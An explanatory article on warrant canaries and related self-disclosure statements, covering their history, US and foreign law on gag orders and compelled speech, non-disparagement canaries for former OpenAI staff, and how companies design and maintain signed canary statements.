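# Warrant canaries and self-disclosure statements in AI research

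## What a canary statement is and how silence can carry information

A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that the speaker has not received a secret legal demand. If one arrives, the speaker withdraws the statement or lets it lapse, and readers can infer that a demand has arrived even though the law forbids the speaker to say so. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide sickened the birds first. Online services have published such statements since 2006. In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI research. It asked former OpenAI staff to say so publicly if no agreement stopped them from criticising the company.

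The web forum Reddit used to include a warrant canary in its published report on government demands for user data. The canary was missing from the edition published in spring 2016. Fortune (2016) read the deletion as a strong hint that the FBI had served Reddit with a secret demand for records during the previous year. Reddit had not announced any such demand and, if the inference was right, could not lawfully have done so.

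### From a repeated statement to an inference

In its 2014 guide *What is a warrant canary?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, describes the ordinary case. An internet provider publishes a report every six months, truthfully stating that it received no secret demands of a certain type in that period, and regular readers come to expect the statement. Then a demand arrives with an order to keep it secret. The statement is now false, but the provider may not disclose the demand, so it leaves the statement out of the next report. A reader who compares the two reports notices the omission and concludes that a demand has probably arrived.

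Silence carries information mainly because the company has repeated the statement before. A company that has never mentioned secret demands reveals nothing by not mentioning them now, and a plain "no comment" could mean almost anything. A commenter in decklin's Hacker News thread *Warrant Canary* (2013) described the canary as a one-bit communications channel in which the statement is either present or absent and both sides know beforehand what the change means.

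A missing canary gives the reader only one bit of information. The reader learns that at least one demand of the named type has probably arrived since the last statement, but not how many arrived, whom they concerned or whether the company complied. The wording also determines whether a canary can be used again after it is withdrawn. In 2013 Apple stated that it had "never" received a certain order, which could not truthfully be repeated once such an order arrived. A statement about the last six months can in principle return in the next report if no order arrived in the period it covers.

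### Secret orders and private agreements

A gag order is a legal command not to reveal a government demand, often including the fact that the demand exists. In the United States, most discussion of canaries concerns the national security letter (NSL), which the FBI uses to obtain customer records without first going to a judge, and which usually comes with a gag order. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2024) identifies five federal statutes that authorise these letters. Recipients include telephone and internet companies, banks and credit agencies. The letters cover records about communications, such as the email addresses and telephone numbers involved, but not the content of the messages. Rebecca Wexler's *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (2014) gives a figure of more than 15,000 letters for 2012, counting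 only those about US persons.

A gag need not be permanent. Since a 2015 reform, the Attorney General has had to maintain procedures for periodically reviewing gags, and the FBI should lift those it can no longer justify. Some companies then publish the letters with personal details blacked out, as Bellon and colleagues found when collecting them. Readers may therefore be able to check what they inferred from a dead canary, though perhaps only years later.

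Companies also publish transparency reports, which are periodic counts of the government demands they have received. No American law requires these reports or prescribes their format, but a company may report its NSLs only as a range, in bands of 250, 500 or 1,000. Under the rules that applied when EFF wrote its guide, a company with one letter and a company with 654 would both report "0–999". EFF argued that even this range reveals something, since a company with no letters has no reason to use the government's formula. A canary shows much more clearly when a company has received its first letter. As Wexler pointed out, that change matters to customers such as doctors and lawyers, who are responsible for the security of other people's confidential information. The permission to publish ranges, which the government granted in January 2014, left out services less than two years old, as she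 also noted, so a canary was the only instrument available to them.

AI researchers more often face private contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a named party, even with true or public information. The two forbid different things, though people often confuse them, partly because employers tend to put both in the same document. Someone who has signed only an NDA may publish a scathing review of the company's product, provided that it draws on what any customer could find out, but may not reveal unpublished test results, even to praise them. Someone who has signed only a non-disparagement agreement may not call the product unsafe, even if newspapers have already published all the evidence.

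Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the confidentiality agreement already covers any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. A researcher who truthfully declares that they have no non-disparagement agreement may therefore still be unable to discuss what readers would most like to know.

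Neither kind of contract is necessarily secret, but either can include a duty to conceal the contract itself, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. Such a clause works roughly like the gag order on an NSL, which is why people thought of adapting the warrant canary to private contracts.

### From a mailing list to Apple

The usual account credits Steven Schear, who proposed the idea in October 2002 on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptographers and privacy activists. His version involved no published notice. According to a commenter in decklin's thread, a customer would ask the provider whether it had received a warrant, and a provider that had would not answer. The same commenter noted that a failure to answer is hard to treat as a statement, but for the same reason it leaves the customer unsure. A convention that fixes the meaning of silence more firmly tells the customer more, but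 also makes the silence look more like speech to a court.

Something like Schear's method may already have been in use. Seth (2007), a contributor to the security mailing list Bugtraq, recalled that people often used to ask Alexis whether the internet provider Panix had Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting internet traffic, running on its network, and Alexis would answer "no". Seth thought this was safer than a web page because taking a page down might count as communication, while failing to answer a question would not. Seth was recalling this several years later, and his account alone doesn't establish whether the practice came before Schear's method.

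Librarians publicized the idea. *Everything you should know about … warrant canaries* (Gilens, 2014) relates that in 2002 the FBI used the new USA PATRIOT Act to demand that libraries secretly hand over records of what patrons read and did online. By 17 December 2002, Boing Boing (2002) was pointing readers to a set of "technically legal" signs, made by the librarian Jessamyn West, that libraries could use to tip off their patrons. The best known announced that the FBI had not been there and advised patrons to watch for the sign's removal. Scoop's *US Librarians Strike Back* reproduced the signs along with West's underlying assumption that telling people about an FBI visit is illegal only if the visit took place. West later wrote, in *The FBI, and whether they've been here or not*, that she "certainly" had not thought up the idea and had only given it some traction.

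A reader of that post objected that their own library belonged to a county-wide consortium, which had handed its catalogue system to an outside vendor and its email to Google. The FBI could go to any of the three without the library ever finding out, and the library would honestly keep its sign up while the government read the records. The objection applies well beyond libraries, because a canary covers only what the speaker knows.

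The storage company rsync.net brought the practice into commercial use in 2006. Each week it published a declaration that it had received no warrants and undergone no searches or seizures. It signed the text cryptographically so that outsiders could not forge it, and added a current news headline to prove the date. Larger companies adopted canaries after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. That November, Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the government's bulk collection of telephone records. By April 2014, EFF listed eleven providers with canaries. The wording varied widely. Pinterest's canary read "National security: 0", while a provider called Vilain copied the librarians' sign almost word for word. Commsrisk's *Using Canaries to Protect Privacy* named other adopters, including Reddit,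 the Internet Archive and the phone maker Silent Circle.

### Company canaries, personal pages and collected statements

All of these are company canaries: an organisation publishes the statement before any order arrives and stops if one does. They belong to a wider class, the self-disclosure statement, in which a person or organisation states publicly which obligations, interests or orders do or do not bind them. Two further forms matter for AI research. ("Canary strings", the unique markers that test-makers place in their files to keep them out of AI training data, or to detect them there, share only the name.)

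A personal canary page is a statement on a researcher's own website, preferably dated, that they are under no secret agreement. The researcher takes the page down on signing one. The suggestion circulated in 2024 as the OpenAI agreements came to light. It closely resembles the company canary, except that the researcher has to agree to the contract, whereas an NSL is imposed on its recipient. The employer drafting the contract can also look at the researcher's website first. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* warned that a private contract, unlike a government order, may well be able to require speech, and that companies could write future agreements with canaries in mind.

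Collected statements let readers compare one person with others in a similar position, rather than with that person's own past, as they would with a company canary or a personal page. Nobody therefore needs to have said anything in advance. Somebody lists people who may have signed a secret agreement, invites anyone not bound by one to say so, and records who has answered. In an example from the same discussion, a company has released Bob and Joe from their agreements but not Alice. When Bob and Joe announce their release, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous, although she has done nothing.

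This has a large practical advantage because the collecting can begin after the secret agreements are in force, when it is too late to set up a canary. But it is less reliable, since Alice's name may be missing only because she is on holiday or never saw the list. A non-disparagement canary is a self-disclosure statement that the speaker is not bound by any non-disparagement agreement. It can take either form, and readers should know which before they draw conclusions from a missing name.

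### When silence is informative

These forms work only if the speaker is free to stop making the statement and unwilling to lie. If an order or a contract could compel a company to keep its canary in place, the canary would look the same before and after the event it was meant to reveal. American practice relies on the argument that the government can impose silence but cannot compel a false statement. However, a speaker may still lie voluntarily or give in to threats that no court ever sees. Technical precautions do not remove this problem. As rsync.net acknowledged of its own signed messages, a signature stops a third party from forging a declaration but does not stop someone from forcing the company to make a false one.

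Those two conditions decide whether a reader can trust a statement that is still in place. Inferring something from a missing statement also requires that the speaker would have kept making it if nothing had happened. This condition easily fails. When Apple's Section 215 sentence disappeared from its reports, observers suspected a secret order, but Wexler judged that a change in Apple's reporting format was the likelier cause. If so, it was a false alarm, meaning a missing or changed canary, or a silence, that has an innocent explanation. For collected statements, the equivalent condition is that a person who was free to speak would have come forward, and this is even less likely to hold. One former OpenAI employee wrote that they had kept quiet even after the company released them from the non-disparagement clause, because they still seemed to have a duty to hide that the clause had existed.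 They spoke up only after asking for permission.

Finally, a canary works only if someone notices when it changes. Apple's sentence had already been missing from two successive reports when the press reported its disappearance in September 2014. The following year, EFF and several partners launched Canary Watch, a website that tracked changes to known canaries, reasoning that people who don't follow a particular canary may never learn that it has changed. Journalists and lawyers read Apple's reports, but a single researcher's personal page may have no regular readers, and its removal might well go unnoticed. A shared list of names is easier to watch because one reader can check all the entries in one place.

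## Whether a company may lawfully publish a canary and take it down

Publishing a canary, withdrawing it and keeping it up under compulsion are separate acts, and the law could treat each differently. In the United States, a company that has received no order has good legal grounds for saying so. It is much less certain whether the company may take that statement down after receiving an order, or whether a court could make it repeat the statement once it has become false. No court is publicly known to have ruled on either point.

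### What a gag order forbids

*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a decision of the federal appeals court for California and other western states (the Ninth Circuit), sets out the American secrecy rules. The FBI may attach a gag to a national security letter (NSL) if a senior official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which can reach the content of messages and usually must be approved by a special court, carry a similar duty of secrecy.

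Recipients have fought these gags for two decades. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, brought the first publicly known challenge in 2004 and could not reveal his name until 2010, as *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* recounts. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* that the gag was constitutional only if the FBI had to ask a judge to uphold it whenever a recipient notified the FBI of an objection. In March 2013 Judge Susan Illston in California went further and ruled that the gags violated the First Amendment. She found that they banned any mention of a letter's existence even where secrecy about its contents would have been enough.

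Her reasoning would have made most canaries unnecessary, but Congress amended the statute in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the amended gag in 2017, in an opinion it revised in 2022. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The gag passed this test partly because the FBI must assess each recipient individually and a judge can review whether the secrecy is still necessary.

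A company that withdraws its canary cannot count on a court to find the gag void. It has to argue that its silence does not break the gag, or that its only alternative was to lie.

### The case against a compelled lie

Compelled speech is speech that the state forces someone to make. The modern doctrine begins with *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia required pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance, and its schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the refusal. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court ruled for George Maynard, whom New Hampshire had prosecuted for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects both the right to speak and the right to refrain from speaking, and that the state could identify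 cars by less drastic means.

The government might argue that a canary differs from the speech protected in earlier compelled-speech cases because it states a fact rather than a conviction. The Supreme Court largely rejected that argument in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), when it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of earlier collections had reached charities. The Court treated the requirement as a burden on protected speech even though the figures were true.

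*Jackler v. Byrne* (2011) extended the protection to people who refuse to state falsehoods. Jason Jackler, a probationary police officer in Middletown, New York, had filed a report supporting a complaint that a colleague struck a handcuffed man. His superiors pressed him to replace it with a false one. He refused and lost his job, and the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment protected his refusal.

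Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* (2014) brought a concurring opinion by Judge Robert Sack into the debate on canaries. Sack suggested that the state's power to compel speech "may well be more strictly limited" than its power to compel silence. He observed that the Soviet purge trials of the 1930s are notorious largely because of the confessions that interrogators extracted. Galileo's case would probably be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him declare that it does not. But Sack expressly left the question open because the case did not require him to decide it, and his remark binds no court.

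Wexler applied these ideas to canaries. She wrote that courts apply strict scrutiny when the government forces someone to make a true statement for the sake of its message, except in a narrow class of commercial disclosures. The government would want a false canary only for its message that no order has arrived, so forcing a company to lie in this way must call for strict scrutiny too. The exception for commercial disclosures would be hard to invoke because it exists to inform consumers, and a false canary misinforms them.

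The government would then have to show that no less restrictive measure would serve its purpose. Wexler suggested letting a company with a canary switch to a reporting band, which the government already allowed, instead of making it lie. She anticipated the objection that the switch itself would tell readers that the number of orders had risen from zero to at least one. Even so, she thought the government would find a compelled lie harder to justify than a gag.

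Wexler also argued that a gag interrupts a company with a canary, because the company was already speaking about secret orders. This challenged the government's standard defence that gags suppress only what a recipient has learned from the government and do not interrupt anything the recipient was already saying.

Part of Wexler's argument has weakened since 2014. It was unclear then whether an ordinary gag would face strict scrutiny, and she expected a compelled lie to trigger that tougher test. The Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to the gags themselves and upholds them. A company in California would therefore have to persuade the court that strict scrutiny forbids compelling a lie even though it permits compelling silence. Sack's remark supports that distinction, but no court has yet relied on it in a case about secret orders.

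### Why removal might still break the gag

A court could accept all of this and still punish the company for taking its canary down, because the company had told readers in advance what the removal would mean. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging service Signal, reported in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected removing or not renewing a canary to have much the same legal consequences as an open announcement. He did not name the lawyers or give their reasoning, but his report is a reason not to treat the theory as settled.

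The security expert Bruce Schneier was equally doubtful. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, Schneier (2016) wrote that a gag order is serious and "this sort of high-school trick won't fool ...", though he conceded that canaries seemed to be working so far. A reader of his blog replied that nobody needs to fool the judge, who may understand the canary perfectly well and still have little power to order a company to lie. This is a good answer if the government asks a court to keep the canary in place, but a weaker one if the government waits for the removal and then asks for a penalty.

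How a company ends the statement may matter. Another reader, Robert Thau, pointed out that Reddit had not deleted anything. It said in its report for 2014 that it had received no NSLs, and did not mention them in its report for 2015. To find a breach, a court would have to hold that Reddit had a duty to write a new, false sentence. A company that removes a sentence from a web page is at greater legal risk, because it has taken a deliberate step after receiving the order.

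A public prosecution for removing a canary would confirm what the gag order was meant to hide. The government could avoid this by asking a court to seal the case, so the absence of known prosecutions is only weak evidence that removal is lawful. It may equally mean that no removal has yet done enough harm to justify prosecution.

The case of the email service Lavabit is partly comparable. In 2013, its founder, Ladar Levison, received secret orders for customer records. He shut the service down and told the public that Congress had passed laws limiting what he could say, and journalists quickly guessed why he had closed it. According to Wexler, the contempt ruling against Levison concerned his delay in complying with the orders. The ruling therefore did not settle whether an indirect public hint violates a gag order.

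### Twitter's suit and the number zero

Twitter instead asked for permission before publishing. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report covering the second half of 2013. According to Bress and VanDyke, Twitter wanted to give the exact number of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including "zero" for any type it had not received, and to offer narrow ranges such as 1–24 and 1–99. The FBI replied in September that this information was classified. Twitter could tell users that the orders affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but it could not include the figures it wanted, and it sued in October.

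Just Security explained that most posts on Twitter are public, so the government probably had little use for secret orders there. It was important to Twitter to show this by reporting zero, instead of the same "0–999" as a large email provider. According to Twitter's complaint, the government considered the company bound by a January 2014 agreement with other companies, which Twitter had not signed. Just Security thought Twitter's claim that it could report zero looked like "a slam dunk", since a company that has not received an order has nothing to keep secret. Smaller companies were meanwhile publishing their zeros without asking permission, which Twitter also complained about.

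In June 2015, with the case still pending, Congress wrote the reporting rules into the USA FREEDOM Act and added narrower bands. A company under a gag may now choose among four formats:

| Frequency | What the company reports | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | NSLs, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data, with some further breakdown | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three groups, with less breakdown | 0–499 |
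| Twice a year | All national security demands combined | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All national security demands combined | 0–99 |

Formats that give more detail about the types of orders report the numbers in wider bands. The lowest band in every format includes zero, and a company that reports one category in a format must report all the others. Judge Bress gave the example of a company with one FISA order for content, three for other data and no NSLs. If it chooses the second format, it must report "0–499" for each category and may not add that it received no NSLs.

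The district court at first refused to rule for the government, finding its justification inadequate, and ordered it to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check, but the government still would not show him the classified evidence, saying he did not need to know it. After two more rounds of classified declarations, the judge ruled for the government in April 2020. Twitter lost again in the Ninth Circuit on 6 March 2023.

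The Ninth Circuit's decision rested mainly on secret evidence that the judges could not describe. They concluded that Twitter's figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was and was not watching. Judge VanDyke, who would have decided the case on the public evidence alone, explained more fully why the reporting bands start at zero. According to the FBI official Jay Tabb, a lowest band starting at one would let adversaries see whether the government was collecting from a platform or had recently begun to. The bands start at zero to conceal the arrival of a first order, which removing a canary would reveal.

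This weakens Wexler's less restrictive alternative. If the government has a compelling interest in hiding the step from zero to one, a court may not accept that a company could replace its canary with a band. The company would then have to argue that the interest, however strong, does not justify making it lie.

The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2023) that the restrictions apply only to people and companies already under a duty of secrecy, and the Ninth Circuit treated Twitter as one of these. A company that has never received an NSL or a FISA order therefore appears free under the ruling to say so, despite what the government told Twitter in 2014.

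A company under a gag for a single NSL is not allowed to announce that it has received no FISA orders, even if that is true. If its canary has a separate line for each type of order, the company may therefore have to take down all the lines when the first order of any type arrives, and readers will be unable to tell which one became false.

*Twitter v. Garland* did not decide whether the government can compel a company to lie, because Twitter was asking to publish a statement, not resisting an order to keep one in place. Just Security had predicted at the outset that the suit would leave this question open. Judge Bress did discuss a related Supreme Court decision, *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), which both sides could use in a future case. It held that Florida could not permanently stop a grand jury witness from disclosing his own testimony, but left in place a ban on disclosing what other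 witnesses had said. A company could compare its canary to the witness's own testimony, since it was making the statement before the government approached it. The government would answer that removing the canary reveals that an order has arrived, which the company learned only from the government.

Twitter, by then renamed X Corp., asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in September 2023. Its petition concerned procedural safeguards and the level of scrutiny, and did not raise compelled speech. EFF urged the Court to take the case, warning that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would let the government bar a crime witness or a victim of police misconduct from talking to the press. The Department of Justice called such fears misplaced, saying the restrictions bind only people involved in confidential national security investigations. The Supreme Court declined the case in January 2024. Its denial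 left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in the western states but did not endorse the reasoning.

EFF and its partners launched Canary Watch in 2015 with an announcement, reposted by beSpacific, that said no court had addressed whether the government can force a company to publish a false canary. They also knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech of any kind. As of early December 2026, no public ruling is known to have settled the question. A sealed ruling could exist, because the FISA court can review gags on FISA orders in secret.

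The company that eventually brings a test case may struggle. Just Security expected the government to force the issue only when it had strong reasons for secrecy, and the company would have to argue without knowing them. Rubin's experience suggests that even a lawyer with a favourable background check might not be told them.

### Australia, Britain and Canada

Companies outside the United States cannot assume that their own courts will recognize an equivalent of the First Amendment argument. The wording of the local secrecy rule matters more, and it varies considerably between jurisdictions.

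Australia forbids the canary itself, but only for one type of warrant. Since 2015 its agencies have needed a "journalist information warrant" to search communications records to identify a journalist's source. Section 182A of the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant. A phone company therefore may not say it has received none, even when this is true. Australia is more permissive about the notices, introduced in 2018, that can require companies to help agencies access encrypted data. A company may publish the total number it has received over a period of at least six months.

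A technical capability notice is a secret UK order requiring a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. Under section 255 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company that receives a notice and its staff may not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the Secretary of State's permission. The section does not cover statements that no notice exists, so a company without one may say so. Google did this in 2025. In the same year, Apple would not confirm a notice that newspapers had reported.

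Removing a canary in Britain looks riskier, since a court could easily regard the removal as disclosing that a notice exists. The company could invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. A British court would therefore weigh the company's interest against the state's rather than start from the American presumption against compelled speech.

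Canada already has one secrecy power of this kind. Its telecommunications legislation, as published by Justice Canada, lets the government order a provider to remove a particular supplier's products from its network. The order may prohibit "any person" from disclosing that it exists.

Bill C-22 would go much further. The minister responsible introduced it on 12 March 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-22*, 2026). Part 2 would allow the Minister of Public Safety to order a company to develop specific technical capabilities, though a Government of Canada (2026) briefing stresses that the Intelligence Commissioner would first have to approve the order. OpenMedia, which campaigns on internet policy, attacked these as secret orders to build government access into apps and messaging services. Its *Government prematurely ends debate on Bill C-22* (2026) protested that the government had blocked committee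 debate on this part of the bill.

Section 14 of the bill as passed by the House of Commons, published by the Parliament of Canada, prohibits disclosure. A company that breaks it would face a fine of up to C$500,000, and an individual up to C$100,000. Each day that the offence continues counts as a separate offence, so removing a canary could become very expensive if a court treated its continuing absence as a continuing disclosure. The company could defend itself by showing that it took due care to avoid the offence, but this would be hard to argue about a signal it had set up on purpose.

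The bill would also require the minister to publish an annual report on the number of orders and the types of company that received them, though the minister could black out parts of it. Even a partial count would help readers judge how common such orders are, which no single company's canary can show.

C-22 is not yet law. The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December 2026, by 58 votes to 6, and sent it back to the House (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The government opposes the amendment that Michael Geist, a law professor, considers the most important. That amendment would require the cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that every obligation they impose by regulation or order is necessary and proportionate. The Senate committee adopted it by ten votes to two, over the objections of the bill's sponsor (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). Even if the amendment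 survives, it might do little for canaries, because the ban on disclosure is in the bill itself and does not depend on an individual order.

Signal has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Its objections include the bill's rules on keeping records of who contacted whom. The House cut the maximum retention period from a year to six months in June, but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal* (2026) notes that any such duty would greatly expand what the service stores. Signal now keeps only a user's phone number, when the account was created and when it last connected. A departure would be far more visible than a missing canary, but it would not tell users whether Signal had received an order, because the company has promised to leave over the law itself.

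## Writing and maintaining a company canary

When a company drafts its canary, before any order arrives, it decides how much the canary can later reveal. Existing designs differ. rsync.net has published a weekly message since 2006. SpiderOak, a cloud backup company, launched a canary in 2014 that needed three signatures, according to VentureBeat's *Snowden endorsed file sharing service SpiderOak to set up warrant canary*. The developers of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, publish numbered statements such as *Qubes Canary 048* (2026). In its quarterly statement of 30 June 2026, the data company Sayari explained how readers should interpret a missing statement.

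| Publisher | What the publisher states | Interval | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsync.net | A list of all warrants and subpoenas since 2006, by location | One week | One |
| SpiderOak (2014 design) | "Everything's going smoothly so far" | Six months | Three |
| Qubes OS | No warrants "ever" concerning the project | About three months | Two |
| Sayari | Ten separate attestations | Three months | None |

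### Which demands, over what period

Readers learn more from the removal of a narrow statement than a broad one. If a company drops the sentence "we have received no national security letters", readers can infer that the FBI wanted customer records. A broad statement can lapse for reasons unrelated to secret orders. For example, Sayari states in its seventh attestation that it has not weakened any security control in its certified systems, which might become untrue if an engineer loosened a firewall rule.

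A publisher can be both broad and specific by making several narrow statements. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has published a set of separate commitments since 2014 and added more in February 2019. It announced that it was withdrawing one of them in its *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019). A company with a single blanket statement would have had to withdraw the entire statement.

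Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Twitter, a US company gains little from separate canary lines for national security letters and FISA orders, because it would probably have to remove both at once. Separate lines are more useful for different kinds of event, such as a demand for data and an order to build a backdoor.

The publisher also has to decide how to handle ordinary warrants that it is free to discuss. A single one would have made rsync.net's original blanket declaration false. The company now publishes a list of warrants instead, with entries for Silicon Valley, Denver, Zurich and Hong Kong. On 9 November 2026, all four entries were "(none)". If police in Denver serve an ordinary warrant, rsync.net can add it to the list and keep publishing its messages. It would need to stop only if it received a secret demand.

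The word "ever" in the Qubes statement has the same drawback as Apple's "never", because after even a trivial warrant, Qubes could never truthfully publish the sentence again. The rsync.net list also goes back to the beginning, but once a gag ended, the company could add the missing entry and resume the list.

A statement limited to the past quarter avoids this problem, but it can be true while an earlier order is still in force. An order that arrives in March may still require the company to hand over data in September, when "we received no orders this quarter" is true again. The company can fix this by adding that no earlier order remains in force, but after receiving an order it then cannot publish the canary until that order ends. A US company might have to wait anyway, since the Twitter ruling suggests that a company still under a gag order may not report that it received no orders in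 a later period.

### How often to publish

SpiderOak chose a six-month interval because, as VentureBeat reported, it expected to need that long to find out whether a demand was genuine and whether the company could fight it in court. With a weekly canary, a company has at most seven days to find out before it must sign or stay silent. Shorter intervals are better for customers, however. If an order is equally likely to arrive on any day, customers will rely on an outdated statement for an average of three months with a six-monthly canary, but only three or four days with a weekly one. A weekly canary also lets everyone, including the target of an investigation, date the order to within a week.

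Frequent publication also causes more false alarms. If staff miss one deadline in a hundred for innocent reasons, a weekly canary will raise a false alarm about every two years, and a six-monthly one about every 50 years.

Publishers can reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by promising a window instead of a day. The Qubes developers promised to publish their next canary in the first fourteen days of December 2026, and they try to plan these windows around the signers' travel. Sayari's arrangement leaves less room for delay. Its statement of 30 June was valid for 90 days, which ended on 28 September, two days before the end of the quarter. A company that reissued such a statement on the last day of each quarter would leave a two-day gap that it did not intend as a warning.

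An expiry date also has a legal advantage. A statement that is true "as of 30 June" remains true after an order arrives in July, so the company can leave it up and not publish another. This is less risky than deleting a statement while under a gag order.

### Who signs

A PGP signature, the kind most publishers use, is a code that the signer computes from the text with a secret key. Anyone can check it against the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the text. Sayari relies instead on its own website and on review by its lawyers, so its readers have to trust whoever controls the page.

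More signers make a forced statement harder to obtain. To keep SpiderOak's canary going, a government would have had to coerce three people in different parts of the world, perhaps under three legal systems. But collecting three signatures could also delay publication by a day or two, which worried some users. When SpiderOak dropped the canary in 2018, it explained in a statement quoted by PiunikaWeb that one employee wrote and signed the text and then sent it to two colleagues, and that all three kept their keys on offline machines and had other work to do.

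The Qubes developers use two signers and treat each signature as separate information. If one signer permanently stops signing without explanation, that person may be under duress or may no longer believe the statements. If a company refuses to publish without a full set of signatures, readers can't tell which signer dropped out.

A canary doesn't work if its signers don't know about the order it is meant to reveal. A gag may allow the company's lawyer to tell only the few employees needed to carry out the order, so an engineer outside that group could sign a false canary in good faith. At least one signer should therefore see every demand the company receives, or the signers should ask someone who does before each signing.

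### Proving that the text is new and genuine

A company could sign a year's worth of canaries in advance, and anyone who later took control of its website could release them on schedule. Publishers prevent this by including information nobody could have known earlier. For its November message, rsync.net used Reuters headlines and two basketball scores. The Qubes developers used headlines from three news organisations and the identifier of a recent block in the Bitcoin ledger, a long number that nobody can predict and a program can check.

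Bartl (2013), in *rsync.net Warrant Canary*, wrote that he would prefer a trusted timestamp, a certificate from an outside service, to a news headline. A timestamp alone would be weaker, because it proves that a file existed by a certain time but not that it was signed recently, so it would not expose canaries prepared in advance.

Readers also need to know that the public key is the right one, because an intruder who can replace the canary on a website may be able to replace the key beside it. Qubes OS prints the fingerprint of its master key, a short code that identifies the key, in every canary and urges readers to compare fingerprints from several independent sources. The note-taking app Joplin started a canary in February 2026. Joplin's *Introducing our Warrant Canary* (2026) describes a new text signed every 60 days with a dedicated key. The key's fingerprint appears in the canary file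 and again elsewhere, but both copies are in the same GitHub project. Someone who took over that project could change both, and only readers who had saved the old fingerprint would notice.

### Keeping copies and keeping to the routine

A publisher should name one authoritative copy of its canary. Qubes uses a public repository that keeps every earlier canary with its signatures, so readers can compare editions. The developers tell readers not to worry if a repost on the website or a mailing list is late or altered, as long as the copy in the repository is sound. Publishers without such a rule can cause needless alarm, and EFF found that some had moved their canaries to new web addresses without warning.

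The routine for issuing a canary is short. In Qubes OS's *Qubes canary checklist*, the developers draft the text in a private repository, sign it, push it to the public one, announce it, and set a reminder for the next canary. Kicksecure, a security-focused operating system, instead takes suggestions in public. Its *Warrant Canary Draft* is a wiki page anyone can read, with a warning that only the signed canary counts. Without that warning, readers could mistake a stray edit to the draft for a signal.

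### Saying what a lapse means

Publishers differ in how openly they explain their silence. The developers of Joplin are the most explicit, writing that they would stop updating the canary if they received a secret order and could not disclose it. Sayari is more guarded, warning that a failure to renew, or any change to the wording, "may indicate" that one or more of its attestations no longer holds. The *Canary Statement* of the email provider Riseup uses similar language about late updates.

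A plain explanation helps readers, but it also gives a prosecutor written evidence that the company meant its silence as a disclosure. Sayari's wording seems a reasonable compromise on this point, but it is too sensitive to minor edits. Its eighth attestation contains a grammatical slip ("or to facilitate bulk collection"), and readers who followed Sayari's instructions would have to treat a correction as a possible alarm.

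The Qubes developers handle this better by also listing innocent events, such as a last-minute signature or a change they announced in advance. They admit that readers may still have to judge whether a correction is a mistake or a subtle signal, and call canaries "a social scheme, not a technical one".

A company also needs a way to retire its canary for ordinary reasons. SpiderOak replaced its canary with a report counting official requests, and warned in its *Transparency Report* that it might be unable to tell users about a secret subpoena. SpiderOak insisted that the canary had only changed, but Schneier (2018) replied in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* that a change is functionally equivalent to a death. A company can avoid much of this argument by publishing a final edition on time, with all the usual statements and signatures, and stating in it that no more will follow. Readers would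 then know that the statements were still true, or at least that the signers still vouched for them, when the company decided to stop.

### A vague canary, corrected

A canary can be well signed and still give readers little information. SpiderOak's read "Everything's going smoothly so far", and its three signatures would prove only who had approved that sentence. The sentence doesn't mention any type of demand, so a company that had complied with a secret order without difficulty could argue that it was still true, while a company with a broken server might feel unable to sign it. "So far" has no starting date, and after one secret order nobody could say when the company might properly use the sentence again.

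An invented company, Example Storage, might write this instead:

> **Statement 12, 5 October 2026.** From 1 July to 30 September 2026, Example Storage received no national security letter, no order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and no order to weaken its encryption. No earlier demand of these kinds remains secret. Our general counsel, who sees every legal demand we receive, has checked this statement. It does not cover demands to our suppliers. We count ordinary warrants in our transparency report. We will publish statement 13 between 4 and 18 January 2027 and will announce any change to the wording one edition in advance. The authoritative copy is in our public repository, with two signatures and today's news headlines.

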